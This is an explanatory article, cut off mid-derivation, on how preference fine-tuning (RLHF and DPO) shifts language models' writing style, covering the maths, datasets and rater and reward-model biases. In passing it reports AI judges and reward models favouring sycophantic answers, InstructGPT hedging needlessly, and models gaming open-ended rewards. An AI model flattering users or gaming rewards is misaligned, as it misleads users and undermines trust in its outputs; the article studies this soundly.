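# How preference fine-tuning changes a language model's writing style

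## Background on pretrained style and preference training

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in the training of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants. It begins after a model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers take pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and adjust the model to make chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones. They do this to produce an assistant whose answers people find useful. The training also changes how the model writes (its word choice, sentence form, length, formatting and tone) and often narrows its stylistic range. Developers want some of these changes, but others are by-products that come from habits raters happened to favour or from the texts in the pairs.

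Three papers established the methods. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used human comparisons to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on four small writing tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to the much larger GPT-3 and to everyday requests from OpenAI's customers, producing InstructGPT. Both used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to score responses and the language model is then trained to get higher scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains on the comparisons directly, without a scoring model.

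### Style as a set of frequencies

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a fixed opening x, multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in any continuation y gives the probability of the whole continuation, π(y | x). A program generates text by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities.

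A base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained on instructions or preferences, has no single voice. Its style consists of how often it produces features such as slang or bulleted lists, and those frequencies depend on the prompt. It is likely to continue a court judgment in legal prose and a teenager's forum post in slang. If one in five continuations of a prompt contains a bulleted list, the model's style on that point is that 20% rate. Style also depends on the sampling method. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so common phrases displace rarer ones.

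Some evidence suggests that base models follow the styles of human genres more closely than fine-tuned models do. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scored machine continuations of human texts on several dimensions of style. A base model, LLaMA 3.1, matched the human texts best overall, and davinci-002, the oldest base model tested, also did very well. GPT-3.5 in completion mode did very well at temperature 1 and very badly at temperature 0. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes collections of such continuations in English and Czech, adds that each model departs from human writing in its own way, and differently by genre. The benchmark comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the models' pretraining also differed. The benchmark paper attributes davinci-002's result partly to its training data, which contained no text from earlier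 language models.

### One prompt, two models

Ouyang and colleagues print GPT-3's and InstructGPT's outputs for a short prompt that one of their labelers wrote. The prompt explains that serendipity means events occurring by chance in a happy or beneficial way, then asks for the word in a sentence. GPT-3 produced three new definitions, each followed by the same request, but never wrote the sentence. One of its definitions was "Serendipity means to be happy with what you have." The labeler's own answer was fourteen words long: "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity." InstructGPT's 55-word answer restated the definition, then described a woman called Lori who moves to a city and finds a marketing job at a company she loves.

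GPT-3's output is a sensible prediction, because a line like that one probably comes from a page of vocabulary exercises and would be followed by another exercise. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, made the same point in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that GPT-3, asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go on to the theories of gravity and relativity, because it predicts a pattern as if the request were text on a random webpage. The training is meant to turn that continuation into an answer. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when the researchers put worked examples before GPT-3's prompt, so prompting alone could already draw out part of the assistant's manner.

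The remaining differences are harder to defend, because nobody asked for the definition again or for an answer four times as long as the human one. This is a single sample, but Ouyang and colleagues report a similar, more general habit. When asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, InstructGPT began by saying that an accurate prediction was impossible and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would very likely just explode. They suspect that their own instructions are partly to blame. They had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, so labelers may have favoured answers that hedge, and the scoring model may have learned this preference, which would explain why InstructGPT hedges even when it doesn't help.

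Style comparisons between base and post-trained models also depend on the prompt format. Base models are trained to continue raw text, and their output tends to degrade or copy boilerplate when they are given chat-style instructions. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) therefore gives the base model a document-style opening and the assistant a chat instruction that ties it to the same opening. If both models received identical prompts, some of the apparent gap in style would come from the base model failing to treat the prompt as a task.

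### The stages of training and their data

The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from crawled sources and including a large set of academic PDFs. A shorter "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens follows, with more code, mathematics and question answering, and then a stage on long documents. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. So even a "base" model may have been trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text, which makes the distinction between base models and assistants less sharp than the terms suggest.

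The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses word for word. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts. Recent training sets are much larger, and people write a much smaller share of them. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe from Amazon that uses 9 million examples from 17 public datasets, several of which contain responses by other models such as DeepSeek-R1. A model can therefore pick up the style of another company's model before preference training begins.

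The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that an open-ended prompt has many acceptable answers, which differ in tone, brevity, structure and level of detail, but SFT teaches a model to imitate only the one in the dataset. Preference pairs show which of these answers people prefer. Because the answers differ in style, the pairs almost inevitably teach style, and developers use them for this purpose. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, adjusted response lengths in their chat model's preference data to encourage concise answers.

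For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, which gives six to 36 pairs per prompt. The term "human preference" is now also used loosely for data like Olmo 3's, most of which people did not rank. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which studies Olmo 3's training, a fixed heuristic supplied 125,000 of the pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the winners and losers for another 125,000 from a pool of 23 open models, and a further 10,000 pairs cover conversations of several turns.

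Many developers add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems and code, where a program can verify the result. In Olmo 3 this comes after DPO. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that goes straight from SFT to checkable tasks, since every prompt in its reinforcement-learning data has a programmatic test, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training. Chang and colleagues put preference training last, arguing that a model can game a reward for open-ended quality more easily than a unit test, and that a late stage leaves less time for this. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, their model's win rate rose from 38.6% to 53.0% in this final stage. The order matters for style because every stage updates the same parameters, so later training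 on code can change habits learned in preference training.

### Reward and the penalty for departure

RLHF needs a way to get from "people chose this one" to a number that training can raise. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater choosing y₁ over y₂ depends only on the difference:

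P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred; if one's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%. A reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Training on the pairs adjusts the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. The single number covers both accuracy and manner, so if raters lean towards longer or warmer answers, length and warmth raise the reward just as correctness does.

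Raising the reward without limit would wreck the text. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model, the reference model, and maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref the reference. The KL divergence is the average, over the responses that the trained model writes, of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the reference answers a prompt with a list 20% of the time and the trained model does so 40% of the time, with nothing else changed. The divergence is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8), or about 0.10. The measure is lopsided in a way that bears on style. Giving up lists altogether costs only ln(1/0.8), about 0.22, whereas putting everything on a kind of response that the reference produced once in a thousand times costs 6.9. The penalty strongly resists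 novelty and the collapse onto one exact text, but it is fairly tolerant when a model drops a minority style.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some randomness and to keep the model within the range of texts where the reward model was reliable. In their first tasks, which were stylistic, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only whether a continuation of a passage of fiction was "positive and happy" or "vividly descriptive". Labelers preferred the model fine-tuned with 5,000 comparisons to the original 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for description. In one example from the paper, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The policeman smiles in all three samples from the model trained for positive sentiment, while nobody smiles in the three from the original model.

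Preference fine-tuning on summarisation unintentionally taught a model to copy whole sentences from the source. In its summaries of news articles, 98% of the sentences were copied. The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy.

Ouyang and colleagues penalized departure from the SFT model, which has been the usual reference point since. The penalty therefore does not count any changes SFT had already made to the base model's style.

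The objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues already stated in 2019. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, derives it step by step. Maximising the objective is the same as minimising the average of

log[ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

over the responses that π writes. The lower part of the fraction is the reference probability, reweighted by reward. Summed over all responses it does not come to 1, so call the sum Z(x) and divide by it. The average is now a KL divergence between π and a proper probability distribution, less a term log Z(x) that π cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, and so the best possible model is

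π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the earlier model, which writes a list 20% of the time, earns a reward of 1 for lists and 0 for other answers. With β = 1, the weights are 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 for lists and 0.8 for the rest, so lists rise to 40%. They rise to 65% with β = 0.5 and to 99.98% with β = 0.1, although the raters' preferences are the same in all three cases. At that reward difference, raters would still pick the plain answer in about 27% of comparisons.

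A response with no probability under the reference model gets none in the solution, however high its reward. In theory, then, preference training redistributes probability among styles that the model already has. *What Broke & Why* says that reinforcement learning in practice can likewise strengthen only the attempts that a model actually makes. The small scale of InstructGPT's fine-tuning is consistent with this. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) put its compute and data at under 2% of those for pretraining, and described the effect as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. Trained models do not always reach the theoretical solution, however. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between it and their models after two million sampled continuations, though longer training largely closed the gap.

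### Direct preference optimization

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to make it disappear. Take logarithms in the formula for the best model and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[ π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The reward of a response is now expressed through how much more probable the ideal model makes it than the reference does. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both and cancels. What remains is a probability of the observed choice in terms of two language models and nothing else. Replace the ideal model by the model in training, write y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, and take the negative logarithm:

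loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

This is the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs. Training starts with π equal to π_ref, so both ratios are 1 and the loss for any pair is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.693.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.30. (Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios affect the loss.) After some training, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.15. The chosen response's probability has doubled, a log-ratio of 0.693, and the rejected one's has halved, a log-ratio of −0.693. The difference between the log-ratios is 1.386, so with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.139. The logistic function maps this to 0.535, and the loss is −log 0.535 = 0.626, slightly below its starting value of 0.693.

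Suppose instead that the probability of the chosen response has fallen to 0.05 and that of the rejected response to 0.0375. The ratios are one half and one eighth, their logarithms again differ by 1.386, and the loss is again 0.626. The loss depends only on this difference, so it can decrease even when the chosen response becomes less probable. This often happens in real training runs and is known as likelihood displacement.

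DPO mattered practically as well as mathematically. According to Lambert, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open in spring 2023, and most "aligned" open models had only gone through SFT. Finding data and settings that worked took until about autumn, and open models trained with DPO quickly followed. DPO also made it easy to train a model on preference pairs that others had collected from quite different models.

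### Distribution shift and style drift

Data are on-policy when the model being trained wrote the responses, and off-policy when people or other models wrote them. InstructGPT's comparisons were close to on-policy, since most came from the SFT models and some from later versions under training. Many of Olmo 3's pairs are off-policy because they came from a pool of 23 other models. Ren and Sutherland (2024) point out in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that the model is likely to give little probability to off-policy responses, both chosen and rejected, whereas on-policy responses tend to be probable because the model produced them.

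Distribution shift here means the difference, before training, between the responses in a preference dataset and those the model would write itself. Rafailov and colleagues assume in their derivation that the pairs come from the reference model. For public datasets where that model is unavailable, they advise first training a reference on the chosen responses to reduce the shift. This is reasonable, but it moves the model towards the style of the chosen responses before DPO begins, and the penalty for departing from the reference does not cover that change.

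Data that start on-policy become off-policy during training, because the model changes and its old responses stop being typical of it. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether this mattered by collecting new comparisons during training. The new comparisons helped with summaries but made no visible difference on the two style tasks, where labelers split 50 to 50 and 48 to 52 between the models trained with and without them.

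Style drift is the difference in style between the model just before preference fine-tuning and the model after it. A large distribution shift may well lead to a large drift, but neither implies the other. The model that writes lists one time in five can be trained entirely on its own responses, with no distribution shift, and will still drift towards lists if raters keep choosing them. A dataset in a style very different from the model's own may cause little drift when β is large or the run is short.

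Researchers usually measure drift from the model after SFT. Comparing GPT-3 with InstructGPT, as in the serendipity example, shows the combined effect of the contractors' written answers and the rankings, but not how much each contributed to Lori's story.

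## How the style of a preference dataset differs from the model's own

A preference dataset can differ from a model's own writing in two ways. One is distribution shift, which affects both the chosen and rejected responses. The other is that the chosen responses may differ from the rejected ones in style as well as quality. They may be longer, contain more lists or bold type, flatter the reader more, or use certain words more often.

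Either gap can occur without the other. Pairs that a model wrote itself can still favour lists, as in the earlier example. If both responses in every pair are bulleted lists, the dataset's style is far from that of a model that normally writes paragraphs, but the pairs don't favour lists over paragraphs.

### Distance from the model

Per-token log-probability under the reference model gives a rough measure of how foreign a response is to that model. For a response made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, it is

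(1/n) × [ log π_ref(t₁ | x) + log π_ref(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log π_ref(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁) ]

Suppose the reference model gives the four tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6. Their natural logarithms add up to −3.73 and average −0.93, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 39%. If the third token is instead a word the model almost never uses there, with a probability of 0.001, the average drops to −2.08, or 12%. We divide by the number of tokens because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response, so any long response would otherwise look unlike the model's own writing.

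A score of −0.93 means little by itself, since some prompts allow many more plausible answers than others. The natural baseline is the average score of answers sampled from the reference model for the same prompts and scored in the same way. If the model's own answers average −0.6 and the dataset's average −1.4, a typical token in the dataset is less than half as probable as a typical token in the model's answers.

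The measure is an imperfect measure of style because an unusual fact lowers the score as much as an unusual phrase does. Very repetitive text can also score higher than the model's own samples, although the model would rarely write it. It is therefore useful to also count specific features, such as the share of responses containing a list, in both the dataset and the model's samples, because the counts show how the two differ.

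The distance also depends on which model does the scoring. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) used two versions of Meta's Llama 2 to score 10,000 biomedical abstracts and ChatGPT-3.5's rewrites of them. They used a related measure, per-word entropy, which is higher when the text is less predictable to the model. The base model gave almost the same score to the human abstracts (1.616) and the rewrites (1.633). The chat model, which had gone through fine-tuning and RLHF, scored them at 1.051 and 0.886. Its scores were lower for both kinds of text, so the useful comparison is within each model. By that comparison, ChatGPT's prose was clearly closer than human prose to the chat model's style. Preference pairs written by one company's assistant may therefore be quite close to the style of another company's assistant, but no closer than human text to that of a base model.

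### Who writes the responses and who judges them

HH-RLHF, an early public dataset from Anthropic, began as a nearly on-policy collection. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's own models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the workers saw two replies and picked the more helpful one. In separate conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one. Workers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and roughly 20 of them supplied about 80% of the data.

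The replies came in three batches. The first came from Anthropic's initial models. For the second, an early reward model selected among several samples. The third came from models already trained with RLHF, which Anthropic updated about once a week. The later replies therefore reflected what earlier raters had liked. They were close to the style of Anthropic's models in 2022, but they are off-policy data for any different model trained on them today.

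UltraFeedback was off-policy for most users from the start, because its responses came from models other than the one they were training. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected about 64,000 instructions and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which included GPT-4, Google's Bard and several descendants of LLaMA. GPT-4, rather than human annotators, then scored every response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

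Cui and colleagues foresaw that a judge's scores might track one model family's writing style. To guard against this, they included small and large models from the same families, so that each family's style would sometimes accompany a good answer and sometimes a poor one. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't do much about habits that strong models of every family share, and length may well be one of them.

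The responses in the two datasets, both chosen and rejected, also differ greatly in length. Cui and colleagues report an average of 305 tokens for UltraFeedback and 95 for Anthropic's helpfulness data. If a model usually answers in 150 tokens, its answers would be shorter than the average UltraFeedback response but longer than the average in Anthropic's data.

Developers accept the mismatch mainly because reusing existing responses takes little computation. According to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build such data, responses from stronger models are high-quality but off-policy. The survey adds that sampling fresh responses from the model itself reduces the mismatch but requires more computation, and that poor samples can make training unstable.

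### Length, formatting and tone within pairs

Chosen responses in human preference data tend to be longer than rejected ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest length bias in the data it examined. Chosen responses also showed slightly more joy and love in their tone, and slightly less anger. The most toxic responses were more often rejected. Whether a response was a refusal made little difference to whether it was chosen.

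A longer answer often contains more information, so a preference for length may partly be a preference for content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate the two. They took 100 questions for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with and validating the user) and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites, so both texts carried any traces of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored it. For vagueness, where the questions needed expert knowledge, the judges were co-authors of the paper.

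The reward models scored the padded answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, whereas people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the reward models penalised it, but much less than people did. They scored the vague answer higher in about 61% of pairs. For both vagueness and jargon, the answer they scored higher was not the one most people preferred in more than half of the pairs.

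For lists, by contrast, the reward models scored the structured answer higher 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often, and the two conflicted in only 12.6% of pairs. The preference for lists therefore looks much more like one that people really have. On sycophancy, people split roughly evenly. The reward models scored the flattering answer higher a little less often than people preferred it, yet they still conflicted with the majority in 40.6% of pairs because they scored it higher in different pairs.

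The length result does not show that people dislike long answers. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so the extra words added no information. The human raters also often disagreed about length. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs with a clear majority, compared with 57% for vagueness.

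All four reward models were trained on the same dataset of pairs, Skywork, which shows some of the same leanings. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one of the two responses was a list, the list was chosen 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature correlated with the reward models' choices at +0.36 on average, and with people's choices at −0.12. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models rely too heavily on features that are only slightly more common in chosen responses. That explanation fits the jargon result well but is less convincing for lists, where people and reward models largely agree.

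AI judges have their own biases, which affect any dataset they label, including UltraFeedback and the part of Olmo 3's data that GPT-4.1 ranked. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models used as judges chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Song's survey reports that AI judges also tend to favour output from their own model family. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that AI judges of creative writing strongly favoured text from reasoning models. Most of those judges were Llama models that predate reasoning models, so they are unlikely to have favoured the text because it was familiar. The paper suggests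 that they may have been reacting to surface features such as sentence length.

### Favoured words

A preference for particular words is harder to detect than a preference for length, because a single word changes an answer little and raters may not notice its influence. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) identified words that a model uses more after post-training, then tested whether people prefer text containing them.

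They first took 9,853 abstracts published in 2020, before AI writing was common, and cut each in half. Llama 3.2-3B Base and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, the version trained to be an assistant, each continued the first halves. They used GPT-4o to remove commentary from the continuations, which left over two million words from each model. The adjective "nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the Base text to 51.4 in the Instruct text, an increase of 8,342%. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2.

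The largest percentage increases are sensitive to small counts. A rate of 0.6 per million in a corpus of that size is one or two occurrences, so one more "nuanced" from the Base model would have cut the increase drastically. The list also contains accidents such as "radar", which the Instruct model repeated from a few abstracts about radar. The overall pattern does not depend on these cases. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and it used 813 of them significantly more than the human authors did in the real second halves. The list also includes 28 of the 32 words that other researchers had already named as typical of AI writing.

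This comparison cannot show that preference training was responsible. Llama's preference stage used DPO, but Instruct also differs from Base in supervised fine-tuning, training for tool use and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to cause overuse of words. This argument is weak because the example responses used in supervised fine-tuning may be full of such words, especially if other models wrote them. Both models also received the same instruction to continue an academic article, so some of the difference may come from the prompt format.

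The second step was an experiment with people. From keywords for 50 abstracts, Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each. The researchers discarded versions outside 90–110 words, and any that contained one of 21 notorious words such as "delve", because readers might recognise those as signs of AI. They gave each remaining version a score by adding up the scores of its words, where

word score = (percentage increase in use from Base to Instruct) / 1,000

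"Nuanced" scores 8.3, "revolutionize" about 1.2 and "of" 0.002. For each abstract, the researchers compared the highest-scoring version with the lowest, and they kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences. The higher-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the lower-scoring ones 1.7, at almost identical length.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Each person was asked to judge 20 of the pairs, mixed with a few checks on attention and English. The researchers excluded 187 people (46.8%), of whom 158 had failed an attention check, 18 had answered implausibly fast and 11 had completed too few items. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, out of a possible 8,000, participants chose the word-heavy version 52.4% of the time.

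This result is significant in a simple test against 50% (p < 0.01), but that test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave many ratings and each pair received about 135. The paper therefore adds a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, which also gives an estimate of 52.4%, with a very small p-value. But that p-value is for a test of whether the share differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is below the usual threshold for significance. The experiment suggests a small preference but does not prove it.

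The top word on the list, "nuanced", did not follow the pattern. People chose the word-heavy version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out. In their earlier study, 201 people in India compared abstracts that ChatGPT had written with and without such words, and similarly tended to reject those with "delve" in the first sentence. For the other abstracts, they chose the versions with these words slightly more often, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. That study had required ChatGPT to insert the words whether or not they suited the content, which probably made some abstracts worse.

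Juzek and Ward think that hurried raters may use certain words as a quick sign of quality instead of reading closely. If so, excluding people who rushed or missed the attention checks removed those most likely to show the effect, and raters working under pressure could have a stronger preference than 52.4% suggests. However, the two versions in each pair were separate abstracts, so they may have differed in sentence structure or clarity as well as vocabulary.

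### Familiar text

Per-token log-probability can also describe the difference between the two responses in a pair. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, used it to test for typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text to unusual text of equal quality. Psychologists have found several reasons to expect it. People come to like things they have met before, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Since a base model learns from an enormous amount of text, its probabilities can serve as a rough measure of how typical a response is. Zhang and colleagues write the reward behind a rater's choice as

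r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the response's real usefulness, π_ref is here the base model, ε(x) is a term that depends only on the prompt, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response with the higher per-token log-probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another base model, GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Being more typical by one standard deviation raised a response's chance of being rated more helpful from 50% to about 59%. An analysis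 of all 28,283 pairs, which adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, gave somewhat lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer is easier to predict than a muddled one, and raters have good reason to find it more helpful. Length may also affect the estimate, because later tokens in a long answer have more context and are often easier to predict, which raises the answer's average predictability. The estimate may therefore include some legitimate preference for clarity and some of the length bias already described.

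The test also doesn't match the formula. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, which falls with every added token, so taken literally it predicts a preference for short answers. The test uses the average log-probability per token. Its result supports the idea that raters like predictable wording, but it does not give the α that the formula requires.

Zhang and colleagues also used five base models to measure the probability of responses in four more datasets, with 2,500 pairs from each. The preferred response was the more probable one in 54–62% of pairs. They could not control for correctness in these datasets, and better answers may be more probable. Some of the preferences also came from AI. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and Skywork mixes human and AI labels, so the preference for lists in Skywork is not purely human. HelpSteer remains the best evidence that people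 are biased towards more probable responses.

Typicality bias and Juzek and Ward's result can both be true, even though the words favoured in that study are ones that a base model rarely writes. One or two rare words barely change the average typicality of a hundred-word abstract, and the rest of the text can be entirely conventional. Typicality bias may even explain the rejection of "nuanced" and "delve", which are words that readers notice. No one has tested this directly, for example by measuring the typicality of the abstracts in Juzek and Ward's pairs.

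### Raters' tastes and users' tastes

Individual ratings are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of assistant responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. This random inconsistency largely averages out over many thousands of pairs, but even a slight bias remains if most raters share it, and training can amplify it. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), collecting more data does not help, because even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer would include their bias towards the conventional.

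A preference that raters share is a problem mainly if users do not share it, and raters and users are often different people in different situations. HH-RLHF depends heavily on about 20 people. Juzek and Ward note that companies often hire raters in the Global South, while most complaints about "delve" have come from the Global North. A popular explanation is that words like "delve" are more common in the English of the raters' countries, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward checked texts from many varieties of English and found no sign of this, though the samples were small, about a million words for most varieties. Age is another possible explanation, since raters tend to be young and most of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT.

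The rating task may matter more than where raters come from. Someone comparing two abstracts on an unfamiliar subject has to rely on surface signs of quality, whereas someone who asked a question because they need the answer can judge whether it helped. A list or an opening compliment that seems pleasant in one comparison may also become tiresome to a user after a hundred conversations, which a dataset of single comparisons cannot record.

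Votes from real users are also hard to interpret. The French government runs a public site, compar:IA, where people ask two models their own questions and vote for an answer. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. The opening of a response can also have too much influence, and a faster model may seem more reliable. These votes come from the right population, but it is hard to tell whether a vote for the longer answer reflects a considered preference or a quick glance.

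Users also disagree with each other, and a single verdict per pair hides this. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* points out that when raters agree little more often than chance, as they can on creative writing, a majority vote mostly reflects who happened to take part. Raters are also limited by the responses they can choose from. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers written to reflect different values, then compared these choices with what 21 language models wrote for the same prompts. The range of values in the models' English answers covered only 41% of people's preferences.

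That survey concerned values such as religious tradition and personal autonomy, not style, but the same limit applies to style. Developers usually build a comparison by sampling a few answers independently from one or more models. When the researchers sampled four answers at a time, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that leaned towards traditional values. A rater who wanted such an answer usually had none to choose, just as a rater who dislikes bulleted lists can't avoid them when every answer is a list.

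## How training on chosen and rejected responses moves probability

A preference pair records only that one response was better than another, but training on it changes the probability of every response the model could write, including the nearly all that appear in no pair. DPO is the best-studied case because each training step depends only on the two responses, the model and its reference copy. Most experiments track the probabilities of particular responses, and very few examine the style of what the trained models write, so conclusions about style are largely inferred from those probabilities.

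### Two pushes and a shared weight

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. At each step, a program works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the loss fastest, then moves them a short way in that direction. For one pair under the DPO loss, the direction is

β × [1 − σ(m)] × [ ∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x) ]

Here m, the margin inside the loss, is β times the difference between the two log-ratios. ∇ is the gradient, so ∇ log π(y | x) is the parameter change that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The step combines a change that would raise the probability of the chosen response with one that would lower the probability of the rejected response.

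Both pushes have the same weight, β × [1 − σ(m)]. The weight starts at β/2, because the margin is initially zero, and shrinks as the model separates the pair. With β = 0.1, it falls from 0.05 to about 0.005 by the time the margin reaches 3. That margin requires a difference of 30 between the log-ratios, so the chosen response must become about ten trillion times more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model. If both responses are 150 tokens long, this takes an average shift of only 0.1 in the log-probability of each token, up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one.

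SFT pushes up a response's probability less strongly as that probability approaches 1. Ren and Sutherland point out that the weight on a DPO update instead depends on how well the model separates the chosen and rejected responses compared with the reference model. Once that separation is large enough, DPO pushes up the chosen response's probability only weakly, even if the response is still very improbable.

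### How both responses can lose probability

Likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response loses probability even as the loss falls, can happen because all responses share the same parameters, and a step that pushes one down usually moves the other too. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out the effect of a single small step. Write g_c and g_r for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Then, up to a common positive factor,

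change in log π(y_c | x) = g_c·g_c − g_c·g_r

change in log π(y_r | x) = g_c·g_r − g_r·g_r

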